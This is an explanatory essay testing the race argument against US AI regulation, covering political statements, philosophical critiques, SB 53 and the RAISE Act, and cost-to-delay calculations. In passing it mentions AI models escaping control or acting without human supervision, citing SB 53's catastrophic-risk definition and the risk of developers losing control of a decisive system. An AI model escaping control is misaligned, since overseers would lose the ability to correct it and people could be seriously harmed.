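# "If we don't do it, China will": the race argument against regulation and how to test it

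## What the argument says

The race argument is the claim that a country should not restrict a technology, because a rival would then develop it first or gain the lead. In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the rival is China, and the short form is "if we don't do it, China will". Politicians and executives use it to oppose taxes, safety rules and proposals to stop AI development. Technology companies have used versions of it in Washington since at least 2018, when the debate was about privacy law.

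Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made this argument in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay proposing that developers slow down the improvement of their models, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. When CNN's Jake Tapper pressed Johnson on the subject the next day, Johnson answered that Congress could not impose a moratorium (a legal halt to AI development) "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", and he tied that loss to national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

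Johnson's own position is narrower than the slogan. In the same remarks to reporters, he called for independent auditors and for transparency from AI developers. In a speech that the Office of the Speaker (2026) published in March, he asked technology executives to keep their investment and technology in the United States and to accept "some minor constraints relative to competitors in foreign countries". So he grants that American firms can carry some burden and stay ahead. He also said that companies are free to slow down if they want to, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position, because a ten-month pause would give China the same ten months whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Johnson could reply that companies can start again as soon as China closes in, while a law takes time to repeal. That is a reasonable point about who should control a slowdown, but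 it doesn't settle whether slowing down would lose the race.

### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan runs together three claims, and a speaker can slide from one to another without noticing.

The futility claim is that restraint is pointless because someone else will build the technology anyway. If American laboratories decline to train a dangerous model and a Chinese laboratory trains it six months later, the model still exists. The claim applies only to dangers that cross borders. A rule on how chatbots may talk to American children, for example, protects those children regardless of what developers in China do.

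The harm claim is that the world, or at least the United States, is worse off if China builds the technology first. Johnson made this claim on NBC when he said that losing the edge "would be a national security threat" (quoted in Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

The cost claim is that the United States loses sales, investment and influence by holding back, even if the technology is no more dangerous in Chinese hands than in American ones. Johnson's warning on CNN that regulation could "smother American innovation" is an example. Some statements are hard to classify. President Trump's remark that same Sunday that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026) could be about armies, markets or both.

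The three claims justify different things. Futility alone is a poor reason to oppose a rule, because a useless rule that costs nothing does no damage. An opponent also has to show that the rule has some cost. Under the cost claim, lost business has to be weighed against whatever the rule prevents. Only the harm claim could justify accepting serious danger at home, so it needs the most evidence.

The claims that restraint is futile and that it is harmful are also in tension, because restraint that changed nothing could not do harm. A speaker can consistently hold both, but only by believing something more specific than the slogan: that American restraint would not stop the technology but would change who gets it first, and that coming second is a real loss.

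### Hirschman and Glover on the form of the argument

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman found much the same patterns in two centuries of opposition to political and social reform. He called one the futility thesis, that attempts to change society will "simply fail to 'make a dent'". Another is the jeopardy thesis, that a reform is not worth making because it "endangers some previous, precious accomplishment". He also identified a perversity thesis, that a reform worsens the condition its supporters want to cure. The political theorist John Dunn describes some of the historical cases in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991). Italian social scientists of the late nineteenth century insisted that democratic institutions never really change who rules whom. Opponents of democracy in Britain and elsewhere in Europe warned that it would endanger personal liberty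 and private property.

The race argument fits this scheme closely. Its futility claim is Hirschman's futility thesis, and its cost claim is a jeopardy thesis in which the precious accomplishment at risk is the American lead. When someone uses the harm claim to argue that a safety rule would make AI more dangerous by putting a less careful builder ahead, it is closest to the perversity thesis.

Hirschman's scheme gives a reason to be suspicious of these objections, because anyone can raise them against nearly any proposal without studying it. A listener therefore learns little from hearing one, but that does not show that the objection is false. A hostile notice in the Mises Review argued that even if Hirschman's account is entirely accurate, nothing follows about whether particular arguments are sound. Dunn, who liked the book, agreed, writing that such claims "can readily be misapplied"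 but may also carry very urgent warnings. He also thought that telling people an attractive action will have no important consequences deters them much less than telling them it will have very unpleasant ones. This may be one reason politicians who start with "China will build it anyway" usually go on to talk about national security.

Hirschman also applied the same method to reformers, whose stock arguments include the warning that disaster will follow unless society acts at once. People who call for an emergency halt to AI make this argument. If a familiar form were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit arguments on both sides of the AI debate.

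The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The excuse can mean that if I don't do it, someone else will. A scientist might defend a job in weapons research this way, by saying that a colleague would otherwise take it. The excuse can also mean that my contribution is too small to matter.

Glover challenged the idea that an act's effect can be too small to matter by imagining a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred hungry bandits. If each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch, each has plainly done harm. If every bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the bandits get just as many beans and the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover argued that an act that contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm counts as a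 hundredth of that harm, not as zero.

That answer is awkward for both sides of the AI debate. A company cannot say that its own haste adds nothing to the race. But supporters of a small tax or rule often argue that it is too minor to change who leads when the lead is large, which also relies on the effect of one action being small. Fifty such rules could together use up the lead, even if none of them visibly reduced it alone.

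Substitution is harder to answer. For someone who judges actions by their results, the excuse works if the substitute is certain to appear and does exactly the same thing. Usually the substitute is uncertain, arrives later, or acts differently. Glover also pointed to side effects, such as one person's act encouraging others. This effect could be large in a race between two countries, since each can use the other as an excuse. If officials in Washington and Beijing each expect the other side to build a system anyway, both may build something that neither wanted.

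The race argument applies mainly to unilateral restraint, which means holding back whatever the rival does. Johnson seems to leave some room for conditional restraint, which means holding back only if the rival does too. Speaking before a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he rejected a transnational agency for AI but, Reuters reported, expected the two leaders to "make commitments to one another".

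### The premises of a sound version

Neither Hirschman nor Glover can settle whether the argument is right about a particular American rule. For that, four things have to be true:

1. China wants the technology and can build it.
2. This rule slows the United States.
3. The slowing is large compared with the lead.
4. Losing the lead does more harm than the rule prevents.

The lead is how far one country is ahead of another. People measure it in months, test scores or computing power, and these measures can give different results. The example below uses months and invented numbers.

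Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead and Congress orders a ten-month halt. Chinese laboratories keep working, end up two months ahead, and use that lead to do more damage than any accident the halt would have prevented. In this case all four premises hold, so Congress should vote against the halt.

Changing a single fact in this example can make the conclusion fail. If Chinese laboratories cannot get the chips for the next generation of models, the Americans lose ten months but stay ahead. If the bill only makes companies publish the results of tests they already run, it slows nobody. If it makes them wait a month for a permit, seven months of the lead remain. If China does get two months ahead but gains only some export sales, while the halt prevents a major accident, the United States is better off despite losing the lead.

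The effect of the one-month wait depends on whether developers keep working during it. If they go on training their next model, every release comes a month late and the lead settles at seven months. If all work stops during each wait, the delays add up. If each generation takes six months of work and Chinese laboratories keep to a six-month cycle, the Americans lose one month per generation. Their eight-month lead is gone after eight generations, or a little under five years.

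Nobody knows such numbers in advance, so the real comparison is between probabilities. Suppose a rule raises the chance that China takes the lead from 20% to 22%. The fair charge against the rule is then two hundredths of the harm of losing the lead, and not the whole of it. Leaving aside the rule's direct costs, the argument succeeds if

(increase in the chance of losing the lead) × (harm of losing it) > (harm the rule prevents).

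If a rule raises the chance of losing the lead by two percentage points, that is a reason to reject it only if losing the lead would be more than fifty times as bad as what the rule prevents. Some people think it would be that bad, so even a slight delay matters to them. Others expect a Chinese lead to mean mostly lost sales. Two people can therefore agree on the facts about the delay and still vote differently on the rule.

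Earlier discussions often split the argument into fewer parts. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, reduced the question to two variables: how desirable regulation is, including its effect on innovation, and whether the United States is on course to keep its lead. The essay concluded that the lead was large enough to allow guardrails even if they held back innovation. Neither variable covers how much damage losing the lead would do, and much of the present disagreement is about that damage.

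### The technology and the rules

The argument is usually about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, and one that was at the frontier two years ago may be easy for many companies to match today.

China's ability to build frontier models depends heavily on compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States tries to limit China's supply through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. Export controls aim to lengthen the American lead by slowing China, so the government can use them alongside domestic rules that may shorten the lead by slowing American developers.

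A follower can partly make up for scarce compute by distillation, in which its developers put a great many questions to a stronger model, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. It also makes the follower's speed depend partly on the leader's. If American companies release stronger models more slowly, others have less to copy.

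Rules can also apply either to the model layer, where AI models are built, or to the application layer, where firms, public services and armed forces use them. Navigating AI Risks illustrated a similar division by putting OpenAI and its GPT-4 model on one side, and the ChatGPT service and uses such as writing an essay on the other. It noted that existing laws already cover many of the uses. A limit on training directly affects the lead in frontier models. A rule on how employers may use AI in hiring doesn't restrict training, but it could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which the essay counted as a separate source of national power.

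Opponents raise the race argument against at least four kinds of measures. A disclosure rule makes developers report something, such as test results or accidents, but lets them keep working. The newsletter predicted that reporting and audit requirements would have very little effect on the pace of research. A tax raises the price of an activity without forbidding it. It might apply to each unit of text a model processes (a token tax) or to the computing power used (a compute tax). An approval requirement makes a developer wait for permission before training or releasing a model, so the delay depends on how fast the regulator works and what the developer may do in the meantime. A halt forbids the activity for a set time or until some condition is met. An objection that is strong against a halt may have almost no force against a disclosure rule, and Johnson made roughly this distinction in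 September.

In American AI politics, "moratorium" can mean a halt to AI development or, nearly the opposite, a halt to state laws about AI. A letter to congressional leaders from Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of the House, and other signatories opposed a "sweeping moratorium" of the second kind, which would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing their own AI rules. Johnson had backed a ten-year version earlier in 2025. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, his reason was that heavy regulation by some states might hamper development and weaken the country against "China and others".

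## The case that regulation would hand China the lead

Opponents of AI regulation who invoke China agree that the United States must stay ahead, but disagree about how much regulation that allows. Some object only to a halt in development. Others object to almost any rule, and they need extra reasons, because a rule that delays American developers by a few days does not obviously change who leads.

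Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the economic relationship with China, stated the common premise in June 2026, when he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he ranked this risk above safety and job losses. In September he said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

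Leading Democrats accept much of this. The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the race argument in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), but they quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that if America falls behind China on AI "we will fall behind everywhere". Schumer nonetheless favored AI legislation, and in 2023 he proposed a framework for it that included safety and accountability as well as innovation.

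### From opposing a halt to opposing nearly every rule

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds one of the strongest versions of this view. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk and argued that American companies, large and small, should be free to build it as fast as they can. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations", as Arbel and Tokson quote him. His position leaves room for lighter rules. Vice President JD Vance's best-known warning is about a pause in AI development, after which Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

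Bessent is more open to regulation than his rhetoric suggests. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he said that the US and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Bessent wanted as much innovation as possible and a high level of safety. His position is close to that of Speaker Johnson, who rules out a moratorium but accepts auditors.

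President Trump's position is less clear. In May 2026 he put off signing an executive order on AI while executives were already travelling to the ceremony, because he thought it might get in the way of the American lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The order set out only "a voluntary framework" for showing new models to the government before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), so he was using the race argument against a rule that no company would have had to follow. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, according to an article on the Office of Senator Jim Banks website (2026).

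In June, the same administration imposed a much tighter restriction when it used export control law to block two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) explained in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the administration had to use that law because Congress had passed no safety law specific to AI. Trump's actions suggest that he will accept a restriction when he sees a concrete security threat and can lift the restriction himself.

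### The exchange of September 2026

The argument was tested in an unusual way in September, when leaders of the companies that regulation would slow supported a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate.

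Trump answered with the race argument, saying that the United States leads China and he wants to keep it that way. He also said the danger isn't real. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he called himself the "Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings*, 2026). He also described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

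The argument depends heavily on the claim that the dangers are a hoax, because if a slowdown prevents no harm, even a small risk of losing the lead is enough reason to reject a slowdown.

David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, answered differently. He told the companies that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He opposed the antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for damage their products cause. Constantin (2026) set out these objections in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture",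 meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals, and told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Sacks was objecting mostly to who would control a slowdown and who would pay for accidents. That is not the race argument, since a voluntary slowdown also gives China time to catch up. Bessent said something similar on September 21: the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to", but the government would not give them a "liability shield". Pringle (2026) reported both remarks in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

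Developers would also find the offer hard to accept. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to competitors that don't, which is the same race argument that is made about countries. Sacks told the leading developers that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back products, and he opposed the waiver that would have removed that obstacle. His worry about a cartel is reasonable, since companies that may coordinate on safety could also coordinate on prices. A waiver limited to safety measures and supervised by a regulator would partly address that worry.

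The administration left room for restraint that China shares. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the administration, citing the race, had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down, but that Bessent was willing to discuss "shared risks" with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. In June Bessent had said that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was ahead. On this view the lead gives the United States leverage, and giving some of it up before negotiating would be a mistake. The argument therefore applies only to unilateral restraint.

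### Why coming second might be disastrous

The main reason to treat the race as more than ordinary commercial competition is that whoever first crosses some threshold in AI may gain an advantage from being first. The threshold people usually cite is building a system good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement.

Suppose the United States builds such a system six months before China, and it doubles the pace of American research. In those six months, American laboratories do a year's worth of work at the old pace, so when China builds its own system, it is a year's work behind instead of six months'. China's pace then doubles too, so it needs six months to reach the level the Americans have just reached. The lead is still six months, but the gap between the two countries' systems has doubled. If the pace keeps rising, the gap keeps growing, and six months might be enough time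 for the leader to disable its rival's defences. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the pace would keep rising, because chips and electricity would limit it.

Some people think even a very short lead could matter. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that if the United States had a model that finds security holes six days before China did, it could use that time to fix holes in its own systems. He contrasted this with China getting the model six days before the United States.

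The threshold reason is strong against a long halt, but it counts against a small rule only if the race is very close or the loss would be enormous. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent put the American lead at three to six months in April 2026. A reporting duty that delayed developers by a week would leave nearly all of that lead intact. Someone who believes in the threshold can reply that even a one-in-a-thousand increase in the chance of losing is too much if losing means permanent subjection.

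But an AI system powerful enough to settle a contest between two great powers is probably also powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its developers lose control of it, so someone who gives the threshold reason can't assume that safety rules prevent only minor harms. To reject those rules, they must believe that AI will be decisive and that its developers will be able to control it without the rules. That position is coherent, but it depends on a technical judgement that the race argument doesn't establish.

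Another concern is how an authoritarian government would use a lead. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that if China won the race it would "seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). Andreessen argued in his essay that China's leaders see AI as a tool for controlling their population and intend to spread that vision abroad.

An American lead does little to protect Chinese citizens from repression, because the authorities can monitor and censor them with models that are good enough for the job, even if American models are better. Coercion of other countries depends much more on relative strength. For example, a government with better cyberweapons than its rivals could threaten their power grids. So this reason, too, applies mainly to rules with effects large enough to put China ahead or close to it.

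### Why small rules might matter

One objection to small rules is that they accumulate and legislatures rarely repeal them. A company may be able to spare a week for testing, but the next Congress may add an audit and the one after that may require a licence. The economic historian Robert Higgs described a related pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which American government grew during emergencies and did not fully shrink to its earlier size afterwards. If AI rules follow this pattern, a lawmaker should judge each one partly by the later rules it makes more likely.

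AI policy has so far been easier to reverse than this suggests. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety reporting on his first day back in office, about fifteen months after Biden signed it. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than an executive order, but Congress can write an expiry date into it. The objection applies to rules of any size, but it is weaker against a rule that lapses unless lawmakers renew it.

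Differences among state laws also burden developers. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China. Cruz made a similar case in the Senate for a moratorium on state AI laws. California's 2025 law on frontier models gave developers fifteen days to report a serious safety incident, while the law New York's governor signed about three months later gave them seventy-two hours. A company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. Compliance becomes harder when states define an incident differently or require separate audits of the same model.

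The objection that state laws differ can apply even when each state's rule is small. But it is a reason to replace fifty laws with one national law, not to have no law at all. A politician who blocks state laws because they differ, and then blocks a federal law because of China, needs a separate argument for blocking the federal law.

Compliance also costs small firms proportionally more. In *Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the Republican political consultant Alfredo Rodriguez argued that large companies can absorb legal expenses that crush startups. He gave no figures, but a duty that costs $2 million a year, for example, takes 20% of a firm's revenue if it has $10 million in sales and 0.002% if it has $100 billion. Legislators can address much of this with exemptions. California's law, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for developers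 with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Exemptions help less with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A startup can build a product on one without paying for its original training. Sacks cited the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, two American companies that built on a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. He argued that treating such models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

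China is strong in open AI models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that the United States still leads in capability but that China is "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution". Leavy (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that users had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. Bessent told Congress in September that America needs more open-source models of its own (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

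Some safety rules that look modest would be severe for models that people can download. Suppose a law requires every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but one that has let thousands of people download its model can't withdraw it, so for that company the requirement amounts to a ban. Leavy made this objection to Amodei's plan, and it is a good one. Lawmakers should look at what a rule requires of each kind of developer, because a rule with a small average burden can still amount to a ban for some of them.

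The adoption argument is hard to combine with the threshold argument, though. If the winner is the country whose models the rest of the world uses, a pause in training stronger models would hurt the United States less, because American companies could spend the time making their existing models cheaper and selling them more widely. Downloads matter much less if the winner is the first to build a self-improving system. Someone can believe that adoption and being first both matter, but a given rule may affect one and have little effect on the other.

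### Does Europe show what regulation does?

Opponents of American rules often point to Europe, which has strict technology laws and few leading AI companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted forty notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In remarks that appear in Grabien's *'Our Message to the World Has Come to Grow With Us'*, Bessent blamed Europe's slow growth on its green energy policies as well as on regulation.

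The European Union's AI Act is too recent to explain that gap. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Older laws are a more plausible cause, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since 2018. But Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant by then. The legal scholar Anu Bradford stressed this history in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), and attributed Europe's weakness mainly to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent.

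Capital is probably the largest of these causes for frontier models, because training them costs so much. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that funds in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States and 40% in China. Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law, but its AI companies attracted only $4.5 billion of private investment in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States, according to the Stanford report. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014.

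Electricity prices affect where companies build data centres more than who designs the models. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. But *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that energy makes up only 2–6% of the total cost of developing a frontier model. European developers can also rent computing power abroad. Expensive electricity is a bigger disadvantage when a company has to run its models for millions of users, or when a government wants the data centres on its own soil.

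The EU market has about 450 million people, more than the United States, but a startup expanding across it has to deal with many languages and 27 national legal systems. Draghi counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. So regulation is part of the explanation, and some of the burden comes from countries applying rules differently. That supports the American objection to a patchwork of state laws more than it supports an objection to a single federal law.

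Regulation has had a clearer effect on when Europeans get AI products. Meta's AI assistant reached EU countries in March 2025, about eighteen months after its American launch, following a dispute with the Irish data regulator over training data. This is fair evidence that rules can slow adoption, but much weaker evidence that they decide who builds the best models. China has required public generative AI services to pass security assessments since 2023, and it is still America's closest competitor.

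"European-style" regulation also includes things that American opponents of regulation want. As Constantin noted, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of an approval process.

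## The case that a small tax or rule would not change the outcome

Many supporters of AI regulation agree that the United States should stay ahead of China, but argue that the disputed rules are too small to affect that. According to this small-burden claim, a minor tax or rule cannot change who leads when the lead is large. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) quantified the claim in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He shares his opponents' main premise, since he takes superintelligence seriously and wants the United States to build it before China does.

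He estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years, or half to one full generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). He also estimates that safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, so a company with a fixed budget would have to train a slightly smaller one. At 2%, American developers who could otherwise train a model 10 times as big as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as big (10 ÷ 1.02).

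The 1–2% is built from several guesses. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities, and Alexander puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He supposes that a company like OpenAI, which pays higher salaries, would spend $25 million on similar work. He guessed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People who work at AI companies told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, which he expects to be outside audits and a way to verify chips' locations, though he admits he doesn't know the details.

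Anyone can check what the laws require, but the numbers are Alexander's estimates or other people's informal opinions. The result also depends on the cost of training. If a training run costs $2.5 billion, the same $25 million of testing is 1% of that, or 10% after the same tenfold increase to allow for friction.

Testing costs don't have to grow as fast as training costs. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. If that continues, a fixed $25 million testing bill would shrink by more than two-thirds each year as a share of the total. A tax on compute would not shrink this way, because a company would pay more tax on each larger model.

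### What the two state laws require

Alexander had in mind California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill that the policy writer Dean Ball had proposed. Both state laws are now final. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they protect unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents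 in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

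The law sets no waiting period and no test that a model has to pass. A company writes its own safety standard, and it can publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model, in the technical document that usually comes with a release. The framework has to cover the use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an audit. The law also doesn't require the company to publish a model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, although Alexander lists one among the bills' requirements.

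California's legislature noted in the law that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. They would therefore spend much of Alexander's estimated $25 million even without the law, so its extra cost is probably smaller than he assumed. For the same reason, the law changes less than its supporters might hope. Its main effect on a careful company is to stop it from quietly dropping its own commitments.

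New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of the amendments align the act with California's law. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A company that hasn't filed and paid may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. This is a registration requirement, since the regulator doesn't approve individual models. Fines can reach $3 million for a repeat violation. Legislators dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so this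 law too is lighter than Alexander's list.

### Converting a cost into days

Alexander gives his result as a ratio of computing power, which is hard to compare with a lead in months or with a rule that makes developers wait. To convert it, assume that each tenfold increase in compute takes the same time, whether from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100. If that time is *T*, an advantage of any other size is worth *T* multiplied by its base-10 logarithm. A company whose costs rise by a fraction *c* can buy only 1/(1 + *c*) as much compute with the same money. Adding any direct delay gives

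time lost = *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*) + direct delay.

With Alexander's range of one to two years for *T*, and no direct delay, the results are:

| Increase in training cost | What remains of a tenfold advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
| 50% | 6.7 times | 64–129 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 110–220 days |

A wait before release can cause more delay than a 10% tax. Waiting 30 days sets a developer back as much as a 10–21% increase in training costs would, and waiting 90 days as much as a 33–76% increase.

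The voluntary framework President Trump signed in June 2026 gives the US government up to 30 days with a new model before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for that period. A legal commentary on Mondaq reported that the administration had earlier contemplated a 90-day review, and warned that the system might become close to mandatory in practice. On these numbers, a voluntary federal measure could delay developers more than the state laws the administration objects to.

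Such a system should delay a company by thirty days at most. The government can test a model while the company prepares to release it, and the company can keep training the next one. Losing customers to competitors may be a more serious problem than the delay. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign sales.

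The formula probably overstates the effect of a tax or compliance costs, because it assumes a fixed budget. A company that expects large profits can raise more money and train the same model on the same date. Its investors would earn less, but the country's lead wouldn't change. And if the supply of chips limits training more than money does, American companies as a group will buy nearly as many chips as before.

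A tenfold compute advantage may be worth less than the one to two years Alexander estimates. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months, which is in the middle of his range. But developers also find better algorithms, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put this improvement at roughly three- or fourfold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a country with a tenth of the compute is about ten months behind.

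Followers may catch up faster still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the least compute any model needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. At that pace, a follower could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute in seven to ten months without new chips. The estimate is very uncertain, and the same analysis gives a range of 2 to 200 for the factor in the following year.

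If the true lead is ten months, Alexander has overstated it, but his conclusion about a 2% cost hardly changes. The cost would shorten the lead by less than three days, and in either case it uses up just under 1% of a tenfold advantage. A direct delay would matter more than under his estimate, because thirty days is about 4% of a two-year lead but 10% of a ten-month lead.

### A delay or a slower pace

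A permanent 2% cost shortens the lead by three to six days once, rather than every year. A wait during which developers keep working also shortens the lead only once.

A rule that lowers the rate of progress is different, because the loss grows every month. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and then progresses 5% more slowly than China. Each month the lead shrinks by a twentieth of a month, so it lasts 160 months, or more than thirteen years. If the United States progresses 50% more slowly, the lead lasts only 16 months. A legislator told that a rule will "slow us down" should therefore ask whether it will delay models once or permanently slow progress, and by how much.

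These figures assume that China keeps the same pace whatever the Americans do. If Chinese developers mainly copy American work, through distillation or published research, an American slowdown slows them too. Suppose half of China's progress depends on copying American work. When American progress falls by 5%, Chinese progress then falls by 2.5%, so the gap closes at half the speed and the eight-month lead lasts 320 months instead of 160. With an American slowdown of 50%, it lasts 32 months instead of 16.

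A country that could only copy would never get ahead, and its lag behind the leader would settle at the time copying takes. Alexander thinks that most advances by either country soon spread to the other or get stolen, which would put China somewhere between a pure copier and an independent competitor. But a follower that has copied its way to within a few weeks of the leader also has skilled researchers and working systems, and may be able to continue alone if the leader stops for long enough. So the follower's reliance on copying protects the lead well if the leader slows slightly, but less well if the leader halts for a long time.

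### Do the small costs add up?

A loss of three to six days looks less harmless if each of the fifty states passes a law that causes one. The Trump administration adopted this objection in a December 2025 executive order, which told federal agencies to challenge burdensome state laws so that developers would not face "50 discordant" state standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order.

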